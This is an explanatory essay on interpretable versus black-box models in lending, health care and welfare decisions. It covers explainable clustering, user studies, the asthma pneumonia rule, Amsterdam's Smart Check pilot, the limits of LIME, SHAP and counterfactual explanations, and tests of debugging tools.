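With many inputs, it is also hard to follow why k-means put someone in a particular group. Dasgupta and colleagues propose small trees of cut-offs that solve this problem. In the example above, one cut at an income of $30,000 separates the two centres, and the applicant's income of $29,000 puts them in the first group. The tree doesn't solve the problem of units, because it approximates a grouping that already depends on them. If debt were measured in hundreds of dollars, a cut at a debt of $7,500 might fit better, and it would put the same applicant in the second group.

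Dasgupta and colleagues show that running k-means and then training an ordinary decision tree to predict each person's group can fail badly. In their example, 1,000 points form two tight groups and two extreme points form a third. The usual tree algorithm first splits the two large groups, because that sorts the most points, but the same cut also separates the two extreme points. The tree is allowed only three final groups, so it has to put at least one extreme point in with a large group, and the total squared distance between points and their group's centre can grow without limit. Their own algorithm chooses, at each step, the cut that separates the fewest points from their original k-means centres.

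They proved that the total squared distance in the resulting groups is at most that of the original groups times a factor that grows with the square of k. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a suitable tree keeps this factor to at most a constant times k × ln ln k. That is only slightly above the lowest possible limit, because in the worst case the factor must grow at least in proportion to k.

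For k-medians, a relative of k-means that adds up plain distances rather than squared ones, they found a much smaller price. An algorithm that picks cuts at random, from among those that separate at least two centres, produces groups whose expected total distance is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

times the original. With five groups, that is about 3.1. When k is large, no algorithm can guarantee much better.

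These are worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical datasets often have good trees. But they prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can always find a tree close to the best one. A lender that wants explainable groups should therefore measure how loose the groups are on its own data.

### Experiments with people

A model can be simple enough to understand and still not help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression.

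In the first experiment, some participants saw a model with two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, and the other half saw only the prediction. The researchers built the two models to give the same predictions on the apartments they used for comparison, so any differences came from the presentation. Another group had no model.

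Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. Those who could see the two weights guessed best, as the researchers expected. Those who could see all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The worst group's average error was $129,000 larger than the best group's, for apartments that sold for about $1.2 million on average.

Participants who saw the two-input model's weights understood their model better than those who saw the eight-input model without weights, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely. Having any model improved people's estimates, but copying its predictions would have improved them more.

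The researchers then tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced apartments with unusually many bathrooms. It predicted $1.5 million for an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who could see the model's two weights priced the apartment at $1.48 million on average. Participants who couldn't see their model's weights correctly went further below its prediction. People who could see the weights also made larger errors than those who couldn't on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

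A second experiment, with prices scaled down to American averages, gave similar results. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth, about half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a red warning on the unusual apartments that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the model, and among those who received it, people who saw the weights did as well as people who didn't.

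The participants were members of the public with no money at stake, and an experienced loan officer might look harder at an odd application. The experiments also measured whether people corrected a mistake, which they could do without understanding its cause. The results are still direct evidence against the assumption that people who can see how a model works will be better at overruling it.

The researchers themselves could easily see from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. So the weights helped analysts look for faults in the model, but distracted people who were judging a single case. A lender could therefore have analysts study the weights before launch, and ask loan officers for their own estimates before showing them the model's. Warnings about unusual cases would also help, but a separate program can produce those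 for a black box too.

### A formula with 42 inputs

More recent work on lending tests how small a formula has to be for people to find it readable. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) trained a transparent model on 395,492 loans. The model is a single equation that multiplies 42 inputs together, each raised to its own power. Few people could follow it, even though the whole equation is visible.

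They simplified the equation in stages and measured how much each stage reduced accuracy. Their measure of accuracy suits rare outcomes, and random guessing would score 0.10 on it.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 42 inputs | 0.886 |
| About six or seven inputs, with exact powers | 0.885 |
| The same inputs, keeping only the direction of each effect | 0.642 |
| Points for each input that is "high" or "low" | 0.329 |
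| Count of the inputs that are "high" or "low" | 0.300 |

Removing about 35 inputs barely reduced accuracy, but turning the rest into points lost most of it. This result overstates how much accuracy points systems generally lose, because the researchers deliberately split every input at its middle value instead of searching for the best cut-off as a tool like RiskSLIM would.

They also surveyed 36 people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers, about the four short versions of this model and of a fraud model. Respondents correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers. They found the three simplest versions easier than the short equation, but disagreed about which they would use. Finance professionals chose the directional rule in 57% of cases, while AI researchers chose one of the two point-based versions in 72%. Respondents had not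 seen the accuracy figures, so some preferred a version that had lost most of its predictive power.

A reader can also see from the short loan rule, but not from its accuracy figures, that it can't assess new applicants. The rule predicts default when the interest received so far is high, the total paid is low and the last payment was long ago. Six of its seven inputs, including these three, describe what happened after the lender paid out the money. The seventh is income, and a high income counts towards default. Most readers would question that, perhaps rightly, but income could be correcting for something else, as age does in the blood-pressure formula. The survey tested comprehension and preference, not whether people catch such problems.

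### The asthma rule

The best-known example of people catching a fault dates from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. The computer scientist Rich Caruana, who worked on it, describes the case in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the scientific association AAAS. A less accurate model made of readable rules had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

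Doctors consulted by the team said the pattern was probably real. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals admitted patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose that 10% of all pneumonia patients died but only 5% of those with asthma did. A model that predicted a 5% risk of death for a patient with asthma would be accurate, and tests on further records from the same hospitals would confirm it. But a hospital that sent the patient home because of that prediction would withhold the treatment that made the risk low.

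The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected the network for asthma, but Caruana worried that it had also learned other bad patterns that the readable rules had missed, so they decided against using it. His later work supports that caution. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) returned to the problem with additive models, and *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists other conditions that lowered the predicted risk, including heart disease, a history of chest pain and an obstructed airway.

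In an additive model, an analyst can set the asthma term to zero without changing the other terms. This makes asthma neutral, but doctors believe it is dangerous and may want the model to add risk for it instead. The records don't show how much to add, and collecting suitable data would mean withholding care from patients with asthma, which Caruana calls unethical. The analyst also has to find every other input that carries the same pattern. "Obstructed airway" may describe many of the same patients, and its effect would remain if the analyst corrected only the asthma term.

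To judge whether the pattern is a fault, someone reading the asthma term also has to know what decision the model will inform. Caruana points out that the original model is right for a health insurer, which needs to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get.

This case is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous fault that accuracy tests miss. But the doctors recognised the fault because it contradicted something they already knew. Nobody would have questioned a rule that overstated the danger of a condition doctors already feared. Readers can also mistakenly remove a strange-looking weight that was correctly cancelling noise. The case doesn't provide a detection rate either, because nobody knows how many faulty patterns the doctors read and accepted.

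### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model that avoided the failures of earlier Dutch systems. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen applications for benefits. Until then, caseworkers had referred suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and find more of the real errors.

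Smart Check was an EBM with 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The problems began with the training labels. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which staff had labelled as justified or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If staff had mislabelled immigrants more often than other people, the model would learn to do the same. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

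In 2022, the city ran the model on past applications, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
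| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off, and the rate for people with a non-Western nationality was almost twice that for people with a Western one. Dutch applicants fared worse on the last measure. When groups differ in how many of their applications deserve investigation, closing the gap on one of these measures tends to widen it on another.

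The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They had the opposite bias, and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and they did the reverse among applications that didn't. After retraining, the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged were almost equal. But the gap between parents and other applicants had grown, and the city hadn't checked for that.

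Before the launch, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, and had then called for an end to the project, noting that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also warned that balancing the data by nationality would not guarantee fairness to narrower groups, such as migrant women.

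The live pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

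Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, probably because justified investigations were so common in the training data. The city could have fixed that easily. Nobody has explained the reversal, though chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, and a difference of that size can arise by chance.

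The project's staff wanted to keep testing for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" hard to justify. The city puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Two readings of the Amsterdam case

Supporters of transparency can point out how quickly people found the faults in Amsterdam's model. The city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents when asked, whereas the journalists had fought for more than a year for similar material elsewhere. With this access, they could score invented applicants, compare versions of the model, and see the effect of the reweighting. They also found the bias against parents that the city had missed. The city stopped after one pilot. By contrast, officials in the national childcare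 benefits scandal, which also involved an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years.

Sceptics can reply that the model was readable from the start and still treated groups unequally in live use. Its curves could not show the bias directly because nationality and gender were not inputs. The city and the journalists both measured the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, which works just as well for a black box. Privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and sent back totals.

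The supporters seem right that disclosure helped, but the sceptics seem right that it didn't require a transparent model. Outsiders could trace the faults because the city shared its code, test results and several versions of the model, and it could have done the same with boosted trees. The EBM may have helped the staff in ways nobody recorded, but we can't tell without a black-box version to compare it with.

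Disclosures can also go out of date. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at picking out applications to investigate and fairer on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry does not include what happened in the pilot.

Amsterdam has since gone back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own test found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The Pulitzer Center reported in June 2025 that the city had promised to study human bias in the welfare process but had postponed the study several times.

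## Whether post-hoc explanations say what the model did

Amsterdam could show journalists the curves of its welfare model. A lender that uses boosted trees or a neural network has no such curves, so a refused applicant gets a post-hoc explanation. Rudin objects that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some cases. How much that matters depends on what the explanation method calculates and how the applicant interprets the result.

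### LIME fits a straight line near one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the black box around a single person:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the person's inputs.
2. Run the black box on each copy.
3. Give the copies closest to the original the most weight.
4. Fit a linear regression to the outputs, and report its weights as the explanation.

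Suppose a black box predicts a 30% risk of default for anyone with savings under $1,000 and 20% for everyone else. An applicant has $600. If LIME's altered copies of the applicant have savings between $400 and $800, they all get 30%, and LIME gives savings a weight of zero. If the copies range from $100 to $1,100 and are weighted equally, the best-fitting line falls by about five percentage points for every extra $1,000. Neither result would help the applicant much, because saving another $300 would leave the predicted risk unchanged, while saving another $400 would cut it by ten points.

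The analyst chooses how much the copies may differ from the original, and often no choice is obviously right. The analyst can at least measure how closely the line fits the black box's outputs and discard the explanation if the fit is poor.

### SHAP shares out a difference

SHAP, which comes from game theory, starts with the gap between a person's output and the average output, and divides it among the inputs. Take an applicant with high debt and an irregular income. SHAP works out the average risk when it uses the applicant's own values for some inputs and fills in the rest from other people:

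| Applicant's own values used for | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.1 |
| Debt only | 0.2 |
| Income only | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.6 |

An input's contribution depends on when it enters. If debt goes first, it adds 0.1, and income then adds 0.4. If income goes first, it adds nothing, and debt then adds 0.5. SHAP averages over all the possible orders:

debt's share = (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3

income's share = (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

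The shares add up to 0.5, the gap between 0.6 and 0.1. Replacing the applicant's income with other people's lowers the average risk from 0.6 to 0.2, a drop of 0.4, and replacing the debt lowers it by 0.5. Both drops are larger than the corresponding shares because the high risk requires both inputs together, and SHAP splits that joint effect between them. The applicant might therefore misread income's share as meaning that a more typical income would lower the risk by only 0.2.

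### One refusal, many counterfactuals

The strict version of a counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision:

minimise the distance between x and x′, where decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Here x stands for the applicant's inputs and x′ for the altered ones. Lenders have reason to like this method. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that it takes little computation, works with any model and does not require opening the black box. The result is also easy to check, since anyone with access to the model can run it on x′.

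But one refusal usually has several counterfactuals, as Rudin points out, and the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three that could change together. Which altered case counts as closest depends on how the analyst weighs a dollar of debt against a year in a job, much as the choice of units affected the k-means groups.

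Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, counted counterfactuals on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs. With a common type of black box, they found more than 100 for each person. For one typical applicant, about whom boosted trees and a logistic regression made the same decision, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression.

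A correct counterfactual can also stop being true by the time the applicant reapplies. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, whose bank refuses her a loan and tells her she would have got it with $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34, when she has $14,000. The bank's statement was true of a 32-year-old with exactly that balance, but a complicated model might refuse a 34-year-old with $14,000, or even a 32-year-old with $15,000.

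### Why a share doesn't predict the effect of a change

The two-input example illustrates a general problem. SHAP's shares always add up to the gap between the model's output for the person and its average output, a property called completeness. They are also linear, meaning that if the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when shares have both properties, using them to infer how the output responds to a change in an input isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem also covers Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's slopes along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual case.

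Suppose a model predicts risk from debt alone, an applicant who owes $20,000 has a predicted risk of 30%, and the average is 20%. Because debt is the only input, completeness requires its share to be the whole difference, ten percentage points. That share would be the same whether predicted risk at $20,000 was rising or falling by two points for every extra $1,000 of debt, as long as the rest of the curve kept the average at 20%. The applicant therefore can't learn from the share whether paying off some debt would lower the predicted risk.

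Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version, that for any pattern near the case and any share, some model has both. If a rule for reading shares has at least an 80% chance of identifying any given rising curve, there are also falling curves that it classifies as rising at least 80% of the time.

The theorem has conditions:

- **The data:** The input can vary on either side of the person's value, and some of the people used for the average have values outside the range in question.
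- **The models:** The type of model is flexible enough to follow any pattern near the case and a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are, but linear models aren't, and their shares do show which way the output moves.

A lender can keep the second condition from holding by training its boosted trees so that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. The falling curve is then impossible, and the applicant doesn't need a share to know that paying off debt can't raise the predicted risk.

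The theorem describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether shares are a good guide to the models people actually train. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, then checked by changing the input and running the network again. They also tested whether the methods could identify the inputs that affected the output most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain slope of the network sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The experiments didn't include boosted trees, which lenders are more likely to use on tables.

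### Methods that give different answers

Analysts often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and hope the results match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods conflict. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

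Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on the German Credit data and on records of defendants with COMPAS scores. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the seven inputs for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German Credit data, which has more inputs, and more still on news text.

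Some of this conflict arises because the methods measure different things. The loan formula from the first section was 50 + 8 × missed payments − 2 × years in the job, and the applicant had three missed payments and four years. Suppose the average applicant has one missed payment and six years in the job. Three common methods then give:

| Method | Missed payments | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|
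| Slope | 8 | −2 |
| Slope × the applicant's value | 24 | −8 |
| SHAP | 16 | 4 |

All three rows are correct. The value for years in the job is negative in the first two because more years lower the score. It is positive in the third because this applicant has two fewer years than average, which makes the score four points higher than it would be with the average number. So correct explanations of the same formula can have opposite signs, even when anyone can read the formula.

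Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account. Slopes agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes at nearby points, and slope × value agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. The methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with those in the second.

Few users seem to resolve the conflicts this way. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more. That would spare users the choice, but methods can agree without being faithful to the model. In the one-input debt example, every complete method that compared the applicant with the same people would give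 ten points, and none would show which way the curve slopes.

Retraining can also change an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs overlap, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. In the previous section's example, one model may rely mostly on missed payments and an equally accurate one mostly on late fees. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. It can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete. Readable models have this problem too.

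### Measuring faithfulness

A natural test of an explanation is to delete the inputs it ranks highest and see how far the output falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how this test can go wrong for a neural network that looks for security flaws in computer code. In one example, deleting the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72%, while deleting a fifth of the words at random lowered it by 88%.

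A random choice of words explains nothing, so the test must be measuring something other than the quality of the explanation. Code with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to it may have little to do with how it judged the original. He and colleagues therefore keep the inputs intact and change the network. They gradually train it to respond to a planted pattern and check whether the explanation's emphasis on that pattern grows at the same pace as the response. By this measure, Integrated Gradients and some related methods worked well even on complex data, where every method had scored poorly in deletion tests.

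This result is compatible with the near-random performance that Bilodeau and colleagues found for Integrated Gradients, because the two teams tested different abilities. A method can locate the part of an input that a network relies on without showing how changing that part would affect the output. Locating the part is more useful to a developer looking for faults, while knowing the effect of a change is more useful to an applicant who wants a different decision.

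### When the lender chooses the explanation

A developer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, but a lender who has refused someone may prefer one that is hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues call the first context cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in adversarial contexts because the lender has so much choice over which explanation to give.

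The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings, the people used for comparison and the model. When Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on the same prediction for the same person, they got markedly different explanations. In a small constructed example, changing only the comparison group moved almost all of SHAP's attribution from one input to the other. Bordt and colleagues also trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions, and found that even when both models made the same prediction for the same person, SHAP could explain it quite differently for each model.

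These choices may all be honest, and an outsider can't show that the lender picked the wrong explanation when there is no single right one. Other researchers have shown that a provider can also manipulate explanations deliberately. A plausible explanation also doesn't mean that the model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues compared a classifier that was 96% accurate on a breast cancer dataset with the same classifier trained on random labels, and the SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart.

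They add that explanations are of little use to an examiner. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the examiner has to be able to run the model, and an examiner who can run it can test directly whether it treats groups unequally, without the explanation.

That seems right for a regulator with staff and access. It is less convincing for a refused applicant, who usually can't run the model and may learn nothing without an explanation. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to abuse, but said in 2022 that they knew of no research testing this. A lender that publishes its formula has no choice about how to describe it, but can still choose which of several equally accurate formulas to publish.

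### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people contest decisions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that popular explanation methods can't do this, even when the explanation is accurate and the applicant's common sense is right.

They begin by defining a wrong decision. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but can only estimate the probability from the inputs. Suppose it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. A refusal is wrong, given the inputs, if more than 80% of people with those inputs would repay but the model's estimate is 80% or lower.

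Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved someone almost identical to the rejected applicant, and suppose that two people so alike should get the same decision. One of the two decisions must then be wrong, but it could be the other person's approval, so the counterfactual doesn't prove that the bank was wrong to reject the applicant.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, when we rightly expect the opposite, and LIME's line fits the model well enough, then some of the model's estimates for similar applications must be off. The errors may be too small to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds a rule, such as "income below $20,000", under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. A conflict between such a rule and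 a correct rule of thumb can prove that some decision on a similar application is wrong, but not which one.

The logic is sound, but it sets a demanding standard. An applicant who can prove an error in a nearby case has a good reason to ask for a review, even if that isn't enough to overturn the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the argument leaves out ethical objections. If changing only an applicant's postcode would have reversed a refusal, the applicant may have grounds for complaint whether or not they would have repaid.

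Reading a transparent model doesn't meet the standard either. The loan formula shows exactly why the applicant scored 66, but not how many people with three missed payments and four years in a job repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal:

- **Wrong inputs.** If the lender's records are wrong and the model would approve the applicant with the correct ones, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Applicants would need to see their data and try corrected values.
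- **Facts the model leaves out.** A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay. Decisions based on more evidence are wrong no more often on average, if the decision-maker uses the evidence well.
- **Disagreement among equally good models.** If 30 of 100 models from the same training process would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse, either the 30 or the 70 are wrong. A model picked at random from that process therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

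The third kind has the same gap they find in explanations. If refusal is the correct decision, the 30 approving models are wrong. The disagreement shows that the lender's process is unreliable for this person, which is a good reason for someone to look again, but it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

The first kind is the strongest, but counterfactuals can help with it only by chance. Suppose one of the three missed payments on the applicant's record belongs to someone else. The applicant may notice the mistake if the lender says that two missed payments would have led to approval, but it stays hidden if the lender says, equally truthfully, that seven years in the job would have been enough. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* calls counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data. Giving the applicant a list of the recorded inputs would be simpler,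 and a lender can do that with any model.

### What each method gets right

Defenders of these methods can reply that much of this criticism concerns misreading. Each method gives a correct answer to some question:

| Question | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Would this change have reversed the decision? | Run the model again | Covers only that change |
| What is one change that would have reversed it? | Counterfactual | Another change may be easier |
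| Which way does the output move after a tiny change? | Slope, if the model is smooth | A larger change may do the opposite |
| What straight line fits the model near this case? | LIME | Depends on how near |
| How does the gap from the average divide among the inputs? | SHAP | Doesn't predict the effect of a change |

The first row covers most of what applicants ask and needs no explanation method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach for harder questions, such as whether any small change in a group of inputs affects the output. For ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the output can't change too abruptly. A lender could easily run boosted trees that many times, but doing the same with a large language model would take a lot of computing.

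SHAP's arithmetic can also be exact. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations of inputs, so general-purpose versions estimate the shares from a sample. Trees allow a shortcut, because each leaf depends on only a few conditions. Suppose a leaf that adds 0.4 to the score requires high debt and an irregular income. The applicant has both, and the person used for comparison has neither. Only combinations that include both inputs reach the leaf, so each input gets 0.2 and the other 18 get nothing. A program can repeat this for every leaf and every comparison person, then add up the results across the trees.

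This removes the sampling error, so two runs on the same model with the same comparison group give the same shares. It doesn't change what a share means, and the shares of 0.3 and 0.2 in the first SHAP example were exact too. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, assume exact values and prove that if a tree can have any depth, one person's SHAP shares don't narrow down how it might classify other people. They do if the depth is limited. The researchers suspect that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for everyone only if it is already simple.

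Additive models are the clearest example of post-hoc explanations matching what the model did. In an EBM without paired inputs, each SHAP share is the height of that input's curve above the curve's average, so the shares show exactly how the output would change. The same is true of boosted trees with only one split each. But a lender with such a model could publish the curves instead of the shares.

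Many black boxes may behave simply near a particular person, and the lender can check whether they do. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose add the results of such a check to the explanation. One card, for a decision tree trained on German loan data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put at least 100 marks in it. It adds that any larger amount will also work, but not if the applicant opens a checking account too. A change of job or in the number of dependants could also alter the result. For SHAP, a card shows how much the output actually changes when one input varies among 50 similar people. If the spread is wide, the shares should not be treated as predictions.

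The cards correct the misreadings that matter most to applicants, but they still depend on the lender to do the check honestly. The range in which the advice holds may also be too narrow to be useful, though the card at least shows this, which an ordinary explanation doesn't.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write their own explanations. If a welfare office asks one to assess a claim, it can return a refusal and a fluent reason, such as "the claimant's income is above the limit". The model generates that reason as further text, and there is no guarantee that it describes the calculation that led to the refusal.

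Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that post-hoc explanations are unacceptable when LLMs inform benefit or bail decisions. The explanations can change after a trivial change to the input, and someone who challenges one is challenging a separate account of the decision rather than the reasoning that produced it. Leonelli doesn't think Rudin's remedy of using an interpretable model is available here, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". The paper reports no measurements, and its examples of unfaithful explanations are methods like LIME and SHAP. But the worry applies at least as strongly to written reasons, because no fixed formula connects them to the model.

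The office can test a stated reason by running the model again with one fact changed. If it lowers the income to below the limit and the model still refuses, income alone doesn't explain the refusal. It can also change something the reason doesn't mention, such as the claimant's name. The output is partly random, so the office has to run each version many times. If the model refuses 80 times out of 100 under one name and 60 times out of 100 under another, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the stated reason is incomplete. Passing a few tests doesn't prove that a reason is faithful, since the model may depend on a fact that nobody changed.

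An unfaithful reason can still be useful if an official can check it. If the law bars claims from people with incomes above a limit, the official can confirm that the claimant's income is above it and justify the refusal without knowing how the model reached it. This doesn't work for a reason like "the claimant's account seems inconsistent", which is too vague for the official to check or the claimant to dispute.

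## Whether debugging tools find the faults they are meant to find

An official can test the reason given for one decision by changing one fact and running the model again. A hospital or lender also needs to know whether its model has a fault that affects many people. For instance, a network might base its arthritis diagnoses on a tag that one clinic prints on its X-rays. People who would allow black boxes count on debugging tools to catch such faults before launch.

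### How to verify a tool

Researchers test a debugging tool by running it on models with a planted fault and on models without one. The detection rate is the share of faulty models that the tool flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models that it flags. Both rates matter because a tool that flagged every model would find every fault but would also flag every sound model.

When faults are rare, even a fairly good tool gives mostly false alarms. Suppose a tool flags 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, and a regulator runs it on 1,000 models, 50 of which are faulty. The tool flags 40 faulty models and 95 sound ones, so about 70% of its warnings are false alarms.

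How good a tool has to be depends on what the black box offers in return. In the earlier example, a lender's readable model made 1,000 more mistakes a year than its black box. A 30% chance of a hidden fault that would harm 5,000 people was enough to favour the readable model. If a tool finds a share d of such faults before launch, the expected harm from the black box falls from 1,500 people to

1,500 × (1 − d)

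This is less than 1,000 when d is above one third. A tool that misses more than half of the faults could therefore still justify using the black box, but only if someone has measured d on faults like the lender's.

### Four bugs in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 feature-attribution methods on image classifiers, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For images, these methods draw saliency maps, like the two of a dog that Rudin printed. The researchers sorted bugs by where they enter, and created four:

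| Where the bug enters | What the researchers did | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Put every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo | Most shaded the background |
| Training data | Swapped the labels of 10% of the images | Almost no visible difference |
| The model | Reset its weights to random values, layer by layer | One family of methods hardly changed |
| Images in use | Gave the model images unlike its training data | Often looked much like a suitable model's maps |

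The methods did best on the background bug. The faulty network could sort pictures of bare sky and bare bamboo into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that shaded only the background, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against an easier target, which accounted for how each method shades a background with no animal in it.

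The researchers compared maps of a mislabelled image from two networks, one trained on the wrong label and one on the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps showed almost no sign of the error. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers had wiped the network's upper layers. Such a method can't reveal a fault in those layers, because its output hardly depends on them.

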